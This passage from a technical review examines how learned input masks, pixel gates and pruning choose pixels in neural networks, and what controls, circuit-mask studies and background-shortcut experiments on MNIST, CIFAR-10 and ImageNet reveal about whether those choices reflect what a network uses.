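Some methods let the user choose the number of pixels, $k$, instead of a price. Abid, Balin and Zou (2019), in *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, replace the first layer with $k$ selectors. Each selector has 784 learned positive numbers $\alpha_j$, one per pixel, and outputs a weighted average of the whole image. The weight on pixel $j$ is

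$$m_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log\alpha_j+G_j)/T\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big((\log\alpha_l+G_l)/T\big)}$$

where the $G_j$ are random numbers and $T$ is a "temperature". Take three pixels for which $\log\alpha_j+G_j$ is 1, 0.5 and 0. At a temperature of 10, the weights are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so the selector mixes all three. At 0.1, the first pixel gets 99.3% of the weight. Training starts at 10 and cools gradually to 0.01, and afterwards each selector passes on only the pixel with the largest $\alpha_j$.

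If the cooling schedule keeps the temperature high, the selectors never settle on individual pixels, and if it starts too low, they settle immediately on poor ones. The formula lets two selectors choose the same pixel, so $k$ is an upper limit on the number of distinct pixels selected.

Abid and colleagues trained their selectors to reconstruct images, without labels. With 20 of MNIST's 784 pixels, the reconstructed digits were generally recognisable. With 50, the mean squared error was 0.026, compared with 0.051 for principal feature analysis (PFA), an older method that chooses inputs using the main directions in which the data vary. On COIL-20, a set of small photographs of objects, PFA had the lower error, 0.061 compared with 0.093.

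The type of layer may matter less than the task it is trained on. *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* (2023) tested stochastic gates and concrete selectors on Grassy MNIST, a dataset of digits against grass. Both selected pixels around the centre of the image.

Pad and colleagues instead replace part of each pixel's value with noise:

$$\tilde x_i=a_i x_i+(1-a_i)z_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i^2=k$$

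Here $z_i$ is Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in most of the experiments. A pixel with $a_i=0.9$ comes through with little noise, while one with $a_i=0.1$ is almost entirely noise. Since the squared gates must add up to $k$, raising one gate lowers others. As a pixel gets noisier, it becomes less useful and its gate shrinks further, until about $k$ gates are near 1 and the rest are near 0. The method then sets the small gates to zero and uses the network without retraining. It always returns the requested number of pixels, even if some of them are useless.

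### How accurate the chosen pixels are

The table gives results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. "Same network" means the network trained with the gates also made the predictions, while "new network" means a network trained afterwards on the chosen pixels made them.

| Method and images | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Classifier | Accuracy with all pixels | Simpler or older methods, same number of pixels |
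|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-concrete gates, MNIST | 219 | 98.6% | same network | – | – |
| Hard-concrete gates, 3s and 8s | about 6 | 91.7% | same network | – | – |
| Stochastic gates, 3s and 8s | about 6 | 92.4% | same network | – | – |
| LassoNet, MNIST | 50 | 87.3% | new network | 92.8% | Fisher score 81.3%, PFA 87.3% |
| LassoNet, Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 80.0% | new network | 83.3% | Fisher score 67.1%, PFA 79.3% |
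| SAND, MNIST | 60 | 96.2% | same network | 97.8% | group lasso 93.0%, sequential lasso 96.3% |
| SAND, Fashion-MNIST | 60 | 83.6% | same network | 87.8% | group lasso 82.8%, sequential lasso 82.9% |

The rows for LassoNet and SAND are not directly comparable. Lemhadri and colleagues used only 10,000 images, and their network was five points less accurate than Pad and colleagues' even with every pixel. Comparing each method with the alternatives in its own row is fairer.

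On MNIST, PFA matches LassoNet exactly, although PFA uses neither labels nor a neural network to choose pixels. With about 2,000 test images, the margin of error is roughly 1.5 points, so LassoNet's small lead on Fashion-MNIST is not convincing. The Fisher score does much worse. It rates each pixel on its own by how well that pixel separates the classes, so it probably chooses clusters of neighbours that repeat the same information. Choosing pixels that complement one another seems to matter more here than training a network to choose them.

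More recent comparisons are similarly mixed. On MNIST, Pad and colleagues found that sequential lasso, a greedy method from 2014, was as good as their own method, SAND, while group lasso was clearly worse. On the HAR70 dataset, to which they had added 100 columns of pure noise, group lasso did better than SAND, reaching 91.0% against 89.7%. Over ten runs, it chose a noise column once and SAND did twice. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* compared methods on LassoNet's six datasets. The two-factor version of D-Gating often did worse than LassoNet and HSIC-Lasso, which chooses inputs with a statistical measure of dependence instead of a neural network. The three- and four-factor versions beat both for almost every number of inputs.

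Another 2025 paper, *AutoNFS*, reports an average rank of 7.7 for LassoNet on 11 tabular datasets with added random features. The baseline that used every feature ranked 12.4, so selection helped, but several other methods usually did better than LassoNet.

*AutoNFS* also compares three selected MNIST pixels with two rejected ones. The selected pixels had higher entropy, meaning their values were more varied and harder to predict, and the paper takes this as confirmation that its method chooses the most discriminative pixels. But a pixel can vary a lot without helping to separate the digits, and a blank pixel has zero entropy by definition. Comparing the selected pixels with rejected ones that vary just as much would be more informative.

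All these accuracies are evidence that the pixels a mask keeps are sufficient for the task. Sixty pixels, under 8% of the image, are enough for 96% accuracy on MNIST. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained on an even smaller share of each image, deleting over 97% of the pixels in photographs of faces.

### When a method finds the right inputs

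For some kinds of data, one can prove that a method will find the inputs that matter. Dinh and Ho call an input significant if the true function that generates the outputs depends on it. A method is selection-consistent if the probability that it keeps exactly the significant inputs approaches 1 as the number of training examples grows.

Their method runs the group lasso twice. The first run gives each input a list of weights of length $\hat a_i$. The second run uses these lengths to set a separate price for each input:

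$$\text{average loss}+\zeta\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|}{\hat a_i^{\,\gamma}}$$

The constant $\zeta$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With $\gamma=2$, the value used in the simulations, an input whose first-run weights have length 0.1 gets a penalty factor 100 times that of an input whose weights have length 1. With more data, the first-run weights of useless inputs shrink towards zero, so their penalty factors grow without limit, while those of significant inputs stay bounded. This second run is called the adaptive group lasso.

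Dinh and Ho first proved the result for networks with one hidden layer, in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020), and then extended it to deep networks. The later theorem assumes the following:

- The outputs come from a network of the chosen form, with limited weights, plus random noise. The network used for training may be larger than necessary, but its size must stay fixed as the data grow.
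- The functions inside the network are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies, but the common function that replaces negative values with zero does not.
- The inputs have a continuous probability density that is positive throughout their range. No input can therefore be an exact function of the others.
- The task is to predict a number, with squared error as the loss.

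The two penalties must also weaken at suitable rates as the amount of data grows. The theorem describes the weights that exactly minimise the penalised loss, and ordinary training may not find those weights.

In a simulation with 50 inputs, 10 of them significant, Dinh and Ho generated 100 datasets of 5,000 examples each. The two-run method selected exactly the right inputs in 63 of them. The group lasso alone never did, since it nearly always kept the 10 significant inputs but also kept useless ones. The two-run method sometimes dropped significant inputs instead.

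Dinh and Ho chose the strength of the penalties by prediction error. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) chooses LassoNet's penalty the same way, using a fifth of the training data. Choosing by prediction error can favour keeping too many inputs, because a few small leftover weights barely affect the predictions.

### Why the guarantee does not cover images

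MNIST breaks several of these assumptions. Its labels are categories, and Dinh and Ho say that extending the proof to classification or to non-analytic networks would take substantial work. The pixels are a more basic problem.

A blank pixel has the same value in every image, so it can't have a continuous density, and nobody can tell from the data whether the true function depends on it. Removing the 67 blank pixels first would avoid this problem.

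The remaining 717 pixels still don't satisfy the theorem's assumption. Most of them are exactly background in most images, and their values are discrete. Almost all combinations of these values look like random static and never occur as digits. Adding a little random noise to every pixel would give these combinations some probability and satisfy the assumption in principle. But the theorem does not give the number of images needed, which could be enormous when only slight noise distinguishes one pixel from its neighbour.

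In *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates*, Yamada and colleagues justify replacing a fixed choice of inputs with random gates by making a related assumption, that each input in the ideal set adds information about the label that all the other inputs together lack. This is demanding for neighbouring pixels, although they call their assumptions "quite benign". They also note that when a dataset contains copies of the same feature, it is unclear which to select. In Abid and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, the three pixels that each selector rated highest were close together, which suggests that they could largely replace one another.

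The earlier example with twin pixels P and Q shows what the two-run method does with exact copies. Their weights must add up to 2. In the first run, every split into two positive weights has the same penalty, so chance might produce 1.5 for P and 0.5 for Q. With $\gamma=2$, the second run's penalty is 0.44 per unit of weight on P and 4 per unit on Q, so it puts all the weight on P and drops Q. If the first run had split the weight the other way, the second would have kept Q and dropped P. The final weights clearly favor one pixel, but which one depends entirely on chance in the first run.

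## Testing whether a masked pixel was unused

When two pixels are exact copies, a penalty on open gates keeps one of them at random and masks the other. A gap in a pixel map can therefore mean that the pixel carries no information about the label, that a neighbour carries the same information, or that the pixel's learning signal was too weak to keep its connections. Six controls help to distinguish these cases.

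| Control | What the researcher does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | Places the same number of open switches at random | Whether the choice of pixels matters for sufficiency |
| Variance ranking | Keeps the pixels whose brightness varies most | Whether the learned mask does better than a record of where the data vary |
| Repeated seeds | Learns the mask again from new random starts | Whether chance made the choice |
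| Changing masked pixels | Alters them in the trained network and watches the output | Sensitivity |
| Retraining without them | Trains a new network on the kept pixels | Necessity of the masked pixels |
| Training on the masked-out pixels only | Trains a new network on what the mask removed | Sufficiency of the masked pixels |

Retraining without the masked pixels also tests whether the kept pixels are sufficient. If accuracy holds up, the masked pixels are unnecessary as a group. But only the last control in the table tests whether the masked pixels could have predicted the label. Even pixels that seem uninformative can sometimes predict it, since networks can classify some photographs from their borders alone.

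Koster and colleagues ran only one of these controls, the repeated seeds. Researchers who design pixel gates also usually run only one, retraining on the kept pixels.

### Shuffling the mask

A random mask is a fair comparison only if it keeps the same number of connections in each layer as the learned one. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) ensured this by shuffling the zeros and ones within each layer of existing masks, then training the surviving weights as usual. The masks came from four methods that prune before training: SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning of the random starting weights.

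On convolutional networks for photographs, the shuffled masks did as well as the originals or better. These methods therefore contribute only the share of connections to keep in each layer, and any random choice with the same shares would do. Shuffling does hurt masks made by magnitude pruning after training. With such a mask, ResNet-20 matched full accuracy with up to 73.8% of its weights removed, but only up to 49% after shuffling.

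Frankle and colleagues also reversed the rankings, removing the weights each method rated highest. Accuracy fell for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, but not for GraSP. This is compatible with the shuffling result, because reversing a ranking can also change how many weights each layer keeps.

Shuffling the first-layer mask moves connections from one pixel to another in LeNet-300-100, but not in a convolutional network. Frankle and colleagues therefore thought shuffling might hurt accuracy in LeNet-300-100, and repeated the experiment on that network with MNIST. For SNIP, shuffling made no difference except at the higher pruning rates. Shuffling masks made before training hurt accuracy, if at all, only at pruning rates where accuracy was already starting to fall sharply. With masks made after training, shuffling hurt accuracy at much lower pruning rates.

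Shuffling sends about 8.5% of the first-layer connections to the 67 blank pixels, which may explain why the network can tolerate it. If the layer keeps 5% of its connections, each hidden unit still receives input from about 39 pixels, of which about 36 vary. If the layer keeps only 0.5%, each unit receives input from about four pixels, so a single blank one takes up about a quarter of its connections.

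Over most of the range, a network whose mask has no digit in it trains to the same accuracy, which weakens Lee and colleagues' interpretation of the digit-shaped maps that SNIP produces.

The loss at the highest pruning rates is harder to interpret, because Frankle and colleagues shuffled all the layers at once and the damage may come from the later ones. Shuffling only the first layer, in two separate ways, would be more informative. Reassigning each pixel's surviving connections to random hidden units would keep the pixel map but change which pixels a unit reads together. Giving each pixel's whole set of connections to another pixel would change the map. If only the second shuffle lowered accuracy, then accuracy would depend on the choice of pixels and not on which ones a unit reads together.

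### Choosing inputs by size, by gradient or at random

Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, directly compared equal-sized input masks on a network that estimates how a radio signal is distorted as it travels between vehicles. The network's input is a grid of 5,200 numbers, 400 of which belong to "pilots", parts of the signal that the receiver knows in advance.

They scored each input by multiplying its size by the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that input. They kept the 1,020 inputs that scored in the top quarter under all six simulated radio environments. They then trained new networks on this selection and on four other selections of the same size, with three seeds each. The table gives the squared error at a moderate noise level, converted from decibels.

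| Inputs given to the network | Error relative to REACH's selection |
|---|---|
| Chosen by gradient alone | 0.95 |
| REACH's selection (size × gradient) | 1 |
| All pilots, the rest at random | 1.25 |
| Random | 1.85 |
| Chosen by size alone | 7.0 |
| All 5,200 | 0.49 |

In the radio data, choosing the largest inputs was far worse than choosing at random. All the useful information in the score came from the gradient, not the size factor. SNIP's first-layer score has the same size factor, but the bright pixels in MNIST are mostly useful, while the large inputs and the useful inputs in the radio data are in different places.

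Whether the 1,020 inputs are enough depends on the measure. The last row shows that the discarded inputs had some use, since the error was about half as large with all 5,200. But what matters to a radio user is the share of bits received wrongly, and at practical noise levels the network with 1,020 inputs stayed close to the full network on that measure.

Ngorima and colleagues ran a similar test inside the network, keeping 96 of the 256 filters in each block and fine-tuning the rest. Choosing filters by their relevance score did no better than choosing them at random. A selection method can therefore beat random choice in one part of a network but not in another.

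Nobody appears to have compared a learned first-layer mask with a ranking by variance alone. REACH's ranking by average size comes close, because radio values of this kind fluctuate around zero, so those with the largest average size should also vary the most. That ranking did badly, but this is not evidence about handwritten digits. On MNIST, the closest comparison is between LassoNet and principal feature analysis, which looks only at how the pixels vary and matched LassoNet at 50 pixels. A simple test would be to rank the 784 pixels by variance, keep as many as the learned mask keeps, and train a new network on each set. If the accuracies agreed, the learned mask's accuracy would be no evidence that it had found anything beyond the area where the ink varies.

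### Changing the pixels in a trained network

Once a mask has cut all of a pixel's connections, changing that pixel can't affect the output, so changing pixels is only an informative test on the network before masking. For example, one could train a network on all 784 pixels, prune it to see which pixels lose all their connections, and then change those pixels in the unpruned network. If the answers stay the same, the full network did not rely on those pixels either.

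The test's result depends on the value that replaces the pixel. In standardised MNIST images, for example, setting a pixel to zero makes it faint grey rather than blank.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a clear case of this problem in a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected internal units to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect, so the selected units matter by the usual standard. Replacing their values with those from other questions also had almost no effect, because the units held nearly the same values for every question. The model needed that constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the units contained information about any particular city.

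A blank pixel coded as −0.42 is the same kind of input. Changing all 67 from −0.42 to 0 shifts every hidden unit connected to them and may change the answer, whereas copying their values from another digit leaves them at −0.42. A researcher who only tried zeros could conclude that the network uses the corners of the image. Copying works best when all the values come from one image, because mixing pixels from different digits produces specks that no real digit has.

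Researchers who look for "circuits", the parts of a language model that perform a given task, have the same difficulty. They keep some connections, replace the signals on the others, and measure how closely the output matches the full model's. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that replacing signals with zeros or averages puts the model in an unfamiliar state, so the search may find parts that compensate for the damage rather than the parts the model normally uses.

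Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the choice of replacement signals matters. They built many circuits of equal size, compared them in pairs, and checked how often the scoring method gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. In a task about completing years, this happened for 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts and for 53.4% when they were zeros. The comparison favours signals from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used such signals when counting the reproduced answers. Still, two researchers could rank the same masks in opposite orders just because they used different replacement signals.

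### Informative pixels that lose their gates

Suppose that half of all images have the label "yes". Pixel A has ink in 90% of the "yes" images and is blank in 90% of the "no" images, so answering "yes" when A has ink and "no" when it is blank is right 90% of the time. Its neighbour B matches A in 95% of images, regardless of the label. Applying the same rule to B is right 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of the time.

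Let the objective be the error rate plus a price of 0.02 for each open gate:

| Pixels kept | Error rate | Price of gates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The best choice is to keep A and close B's gate, because any difference between them is noise and B adds nothing once A is known.

Nearly all the controls would now suggest that B is unused. Changing B in the finished network has no effect, and retraining without B does not reduce accuracy. Training with new seeds closes the same gate again, provided it finds the minimum. But a network trained on B alone is right 86% of the time. B is therefore informative, and the closed gate shows that the network did not need it while A was available.

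If pixel B differs from pixel A in only 0.1% of images, the two are almost interchangeable. Swapping one for the other changes accuracy by 8 images in 10,000, and a given training run could keep either one. An image with 50 such pairs has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, ways to keep one pixel from each pair, all with nearly the same accuracy.

On MNIST, a natural test would be to train XGBoost on only the 688 pixels that it could do without.

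### Recognisable faces from 2.2% of the pixels

An experiment by Torp and colleagues shows how much can be inferred about masked pixels from the ones that remain. They tested whether a network can reveal private training images that it has hardly seen. They used photographs of 530 celebrities, and their main network was ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network.

They put a mask layer in front of this network. This layer multiplies each colour value of each of the 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels by a learned number. They then trained in three stages:

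1. They trained the mask layer and the network together, with a penalty that shrinks the multipliers. They kept the multipliers and discarded the network.
2. They trained again with a separate price for each pixel, inversely proportional to the size of its multipliers in stage 1. After every update, they set a pixel's three multipliers to zero if their combined size was below a threshold. They discarded this network too, and changed all the remaining multipliers to 1.
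3. They blacked out the dropped pixels in the training photographs and trained the final network on what was left. They did this before the usual random cropping and flipping, so that no dropped pixel could slip back in.

The second stage adapts Dinh and Ho's two-run method, but penalizes a pixel's multipliers instead of its first-layer weights. It removed 97.8% of the pixels. The final network was 91.0% accurate, compared with 95.8% for a network trained on the full photographs.

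The attack then used a program that generates realistic faces, trained on photographs of other people, to produce candidate images, and adjusted them until the network recognised one of the celebrities with high confidence. A separate classifier tested whether the result looked like the right person. The table shows how often it did for two such attacks, PPA and IF-GMI.

| Training images | Accuracy | Right person, PPA | Right person, IF-GMI |
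|---|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| Full photographs, training stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| 2.2% of the pixels | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |

The middle row is the important comparison because it matches networks of about the same accuracy, and less accurate networks tend to leak less anyway. Deleting 97.8% of the pixels lowered the attacks' success by only three or four points compared with a network that had seen every pixel.

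No deleted pixel influenced the network's weights, and Torp and colleagues note that certain mathematical privacy guarantees are as strong as possible for those pixels. But such guarantees assume an attacker with no outside knowledge, and this attacker has a program that already encodes what faces look like. Torp and colleagues suggest that this is why the attack works. In the two-pixel example, someone who knows A and knows that neighbours usually match can guess B correctly 95% of the time, even though B never entered the network. The reconstructions are likenesses of a person and do not show that the attack recovered the deleted pixels of any particular photograph.

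The experiment is a demanding test of whether the kept pixels are sufficient, because the final network was trained from scratch on them. It is weaker evidence that these pixels were well chosen. The mask kept about 1,100 pixels, as many as in a 33-by-33 thumbnail, and Torp and colleagues report no comparison with a random mask of that size. The other 49,000 pixels are also informative. Removing one pixel in 45 leaves a photograph practically intact, so a network trained only on the masked-out pixels would almost certainly recognise the faces too.

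### Masks fitted to a finished network

The supermasks and pixel gates were part of their networks during training, so if such a mask cuts off a pixel, the finished network runs without it. Other researchers train a network first, freeze its weights, and then learn a mask to find out how the network works. The usual objective is the same as for pixel gates, prediction loss plus a penalty for each open switch, as in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

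The objection to this is that learning a mask can give a network an ability it lacked. The clearest case is supermasks, which are learned masks that let an untrained network classify digits better than chance. Zhou and colleagues found that random masks left the same network at chance. If learning a mask can produce a digit classifier from random weights, it can also produce one from trained weights that worked differently.

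To see how, return to pixels A and B, and suppose that a trained network answers "yes" when this score is above zero:

$$x_B + x_A - x_A - 0.5$$

One hidden unit passes pixel B to the output. Two others pass pixel A, but the output adds one copy and subtracts the other, so A has no effect. The network relies entirely on B and is right 86% of the time. A connection mask fitted to the labels can do better by cutting B's connection and the subtracted copy of A. The output is then $x_A - 0.5$, which is right 90% of the time, so this mask keeps the pixel that the network ignored and drops the only one it used.

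Changing the pixels in the original network would expose the mistake, since A has no effect on the answer and B does. Fitting the mask to the network's answers instead of the labels would also help, because a single connection from B reproduces those answers exactly, while A matches them in only 95% of images.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter check. If the connections that a mask cuts are unused, partly restoring them should change nothing. According to the paper, ordinary learned masks are very unlikely to pass, which makes it doubtful that they reveal how a network works. The mask that keeps A fails this check. Restoring the subtracted copy at half strength gives $0.5x_A - 0.5$, which is never above zero, so the network always answers "no".

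However, the correct mask, which keeps only B, also fails the check, because restoring half of the subtracted copy of A without the connection that cancels it changes the answer when both pixels have ink. To pass, a method has to treat the two cancelling connections as one part, and the paper's own method allows parts that are not single weights.

As another safeguard, researchers can measure how much a mask itself teaches the task by fitting the same kind of mask to a network with random weights. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) did this with the language model BERT, looking for subnetworks that identify parts of speech, grammatical relations and names. Fitted masks were more accurate on the trained model, and less accurate on the randomised ones, than the usual alternative, a small extra network trained on the model's outputs. The masks' accuracy therefore depended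 more on what the model had learned. In the trained model, the surviving weights for each task were concentrated in particular layers, whereas in a model with a randomised encoder they were spread evenly.

The choice of settings adds a further risk. *Break It Down* (2023) fits masks to frozen networks to test whether different parts of each network handle the two conditions of a rule, such as that one shape must be inside another and touch it. For each mask, it tries different learning rates, starting values and sets of layers. Among the masks with at least 90% accuracy, it picks the one that separates the two conditions most clearly on validation data. This can show that a network contains separable parts. But if many masks are accurate, picking the one that best fits the hypothesis makes the separation look more typical of the network than it is.

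### How many masks fit the same network

Recent work on language models suggests that there are often many. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted one mask to GPT-2 and then a second with an added penalty for reusing the first one's connections. GPT-2 had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name, and it got every example right with either mask. One mask kept 1,158 of about 32,500 connections and the other kept 1,289, but they had only 96 in common. Two random masks of these sizes would share about 46.

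Chen and colleagues also found a mask with only three connections that could do the task. When they excluded any one of these connections from the search, they still found good masks, so none of the three was necessary.

These results also show that a network can fail on the connections outside a mask even when they include most of another mask that works. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-2 on only the connections outside the first mask, accuracy was 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Those connections include 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second mask, which is perfectly accurate. Part of the reason is the training objective. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains that this objective rewards accuracy and small size, but also pushes the left-over network towards random answers. For pixels, training a new network on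 the masked-out part is therefore much more informative than running the old network on it.

Repeating a search with different seeds can make one solution look like the only one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched three times for the connections that distinguish living things from objects, with different seeds and different examples. The number of connections that two runs shared, divided by the number that either run kept, was between 0.8 and 1. For the two masks from GPT-2, this figure is 0.04. The tasks and methods differ, but the contrast makes sense, because repeating a search shows which solution the method tends to find, while penalising overlap shows whether others exist. Koster and colleagues' 50 masks agreed closely, but nothing in the training pushed them towards different pixels. A test could learn one pixel mask, then learn a second with a penalty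 for using the same pixels.

Small networks have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then searched its last few layers, which have only three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. The search left out the first layer, which has too many connections to search exhaustively.

There may be more alternatives when the model is less sure of its answer. Yavuz tested every subset of 12 selected units on questions that take two steps to answer, looking for separate subsets that could each change the answer. Such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 less certain answers and 4 of the 13 more certain ones. Yavuz calls this exploratory, partly because the cutoff between the two groups was chosen after looking at some of the results.

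Two different masks can have the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews the evidence against unique circuits, but also describes networks that learned the same algorithm from every random start while representing it differently each time. Similarly, if one mask keeps pixel A and another keeps pixel B, both networks may be detecting the same pen stroke. The stroke would then describe what they use better than either pixel does.

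## Backgrounds that predict the label

The margins of MNIST images are nearly always blank, so a mask that cuts them off removes background pixels that are also the least informative. In photographs and medical scans, the background can predict the label, as with the sky around an aeroplane or the hospital's lettering on an X-ray. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using such backgrounds.

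### MNIST with the answer in the corner

Changing one pixel creates the same situation in MNIST. Take the top left pixel, which is always blank, and set its brightness to 25 times the image's label: 0 for a 0, 25 for a 1, and so on up to 225 for a 9. Let $d$ be the brightness divided by 25. A network can pass $d$ through a single hidden unit and give each label $k$ the score

$$s_k = kd - \frac{k^2}{2} = \frac{d^2}{2} - \frac{(d-k)^2}{2}$$

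which is highest when $k = d$. For a 7, the labels 6, 7 and 8 score 24, 24.5 and 24. One of the 235,200 first-layer connections in LeNet-300-100 is then enough to classify every image correctly.

Suppose that pixel gates minimise the error rate plus 0.001 for each open gate. Pad and colleagues got 96.2% accuracy from 60 ordinary MNIST pixels, which gives a rough figure for what the digits themselves can offer:

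| Pixels kept | Error rate | Price of gates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner only | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 60 digit pixels | 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Corner and 60 digit pixels | 0 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The best pixel map is a single bright corner. Despite the perfect accuracy, anyone who knows that MNIST's corners are blank would see that something was wrong. The corner pixel is sufficient and the network is sensitive to it, but it isn't necessary, because a network retrained without it could still learn the digits. On ordinary MNIST images, where the corner is 0, the network would always answer "0" and be right about 10% of the time.

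The shortcut is easy to spot only because the corner normally has no ink. If the coded pixel were in the centre, and its code were wrong in some images, the best mask would probably keep it along with other central pixels. The map would then look ordinary and would not show that the network relied mostly on one pixel.

A mark that moves between images can disappear from the map. Suppose the coded pixel lands on a random one of the 784 positions in each image. With the 60 digit pixels open, the network still misclassifies 3.8% of images, and the mark is at any given position in one image out of 784. Opening one more gate to catch it could therefore correct at most about 0.005% of the images. This gain of 0.00005 is smaller than the 0.001 penalty for opening a gate, so the gate stays shut.

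In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) added a rectangle at a random position to about half of the MNIST images and trained a classifier with per-image masks to tell which images had one. For these images, the masks hid everything except the area around the rectangle, and accuracy was about 98%. A single mask for the whole dataset could not do this, because the rectangle might be anywhere.

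### Overinterpretation

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for unexpected cues in real photographs. They define "overinterpretation" as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

One method for finding the pixels that a trained network needs starts from the whole image and masks one pixel at a time, replacing it with the average value over all images. Each step tries every remaining pixel and masks the one that lowers the network's confidence least. A small set of the last remaining pixels that still gives, say, 99% confidence is called a "sufficient input subset".

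CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so this takes about 525,000 runs of the network per image. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of pixels, which makes the method impractical for ImageNet. For ImageNet images, Carter and colleagues instead use the gradient to rank all the pixels at once and mask many in each step.

On CIFAR-10, the average subset of pixels was under 5% of the image. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the image on average to be 90% confident. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 images, they clustered along the image borders.

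The clustering may partly come from the search method. When Carter and colleagues used the faster, gradient-based search on CIFAR-10, it also favoured the edges, while the slower search gave different maps. One network's slow-search map was concentrated along the bottom border, but they traced this to how the search broke ties. Both searches find pixels that are sufficient for the network, so a map of their positions shows one of many sufficient sets.

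Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on images with only the last 5% of pixels, about 51 per image, and everything else set to zero. The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people who saw 5% of the pixels averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who saw whole images. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy when trained on a selected 10% of the pixels and about 77% on whole images.

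Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are real statistical patterns in the data, which networks can learn and people can't see. The random 5% supports part of this conclusion, because even those pixels gave about five times the accuracy of guessing. The remaining 40 points or so are harder to interpret, because a trained network had helped choose the selected pixels separately for each image, including test images, to preserve its own prediction. The positions of the selected pixels could therefore reveal that prediction to the new network.

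Zhmoginov and colleagues built a case where masks do leak the label. They added four solid rectangles to images of the digits 0 to 4 and trained the masks together with a classifier. The masks often showed some of the rectangles and left out the digit, yet accuracy was about 99% because the classifier could tell the label from which rectangles were shown. Uncovering random extra patches of the image cut accuracy to about 33% for some digits.

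Two of Carter and colleagues' results are compatible with such a leak. The new networks were almost exactly as accurate as the networks that had chosen the pixels. And when one ResNet18 chose the pixels, a second ResNet18, trained on whole images, classified only 25.8% of the reduced images correctly. Keeping the same 51 positions in every image, as a first-layer mask does, would be a useful test, because fixed positions can't depend on an image's label.

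### ImageNet backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from their backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Networks trained on backgrounds alone got about 40% to 50% right. In one version, they replaced the object with a black patch, which still reveals its size or outline. In another, they covered the object with a repeated strip of the surrounding background, which makes its size and outline less obvious. The networks still did far better than chance in this version.

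They also pasted objects onto other backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one. Compared with same-class backgrounds, which control for the effect of pasting, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained on only the nine classes. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background could make a network predict the background's class instead. More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but mismatched backgrounds also caused them fewer errors.

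*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 newer and older networks, including vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from images with captions. The researchers pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds, ranked by how much each background's original class differed from the object's. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar. Given only the backgrounds, six representative networks chose the right class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. However, an image-filling program had painted over the original objects and may have left traces of them.

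These figures can't be compared directly with those of Xiao and colleagues, who used nine classes and trained some networks on backgrounds, but newer networks clearly still depend on context. It is less certain how smoothly accuracy falls as the difference between classes grows. Bersch and colleagues measured that difference with the classifiers' own weights, and distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave a different curve.

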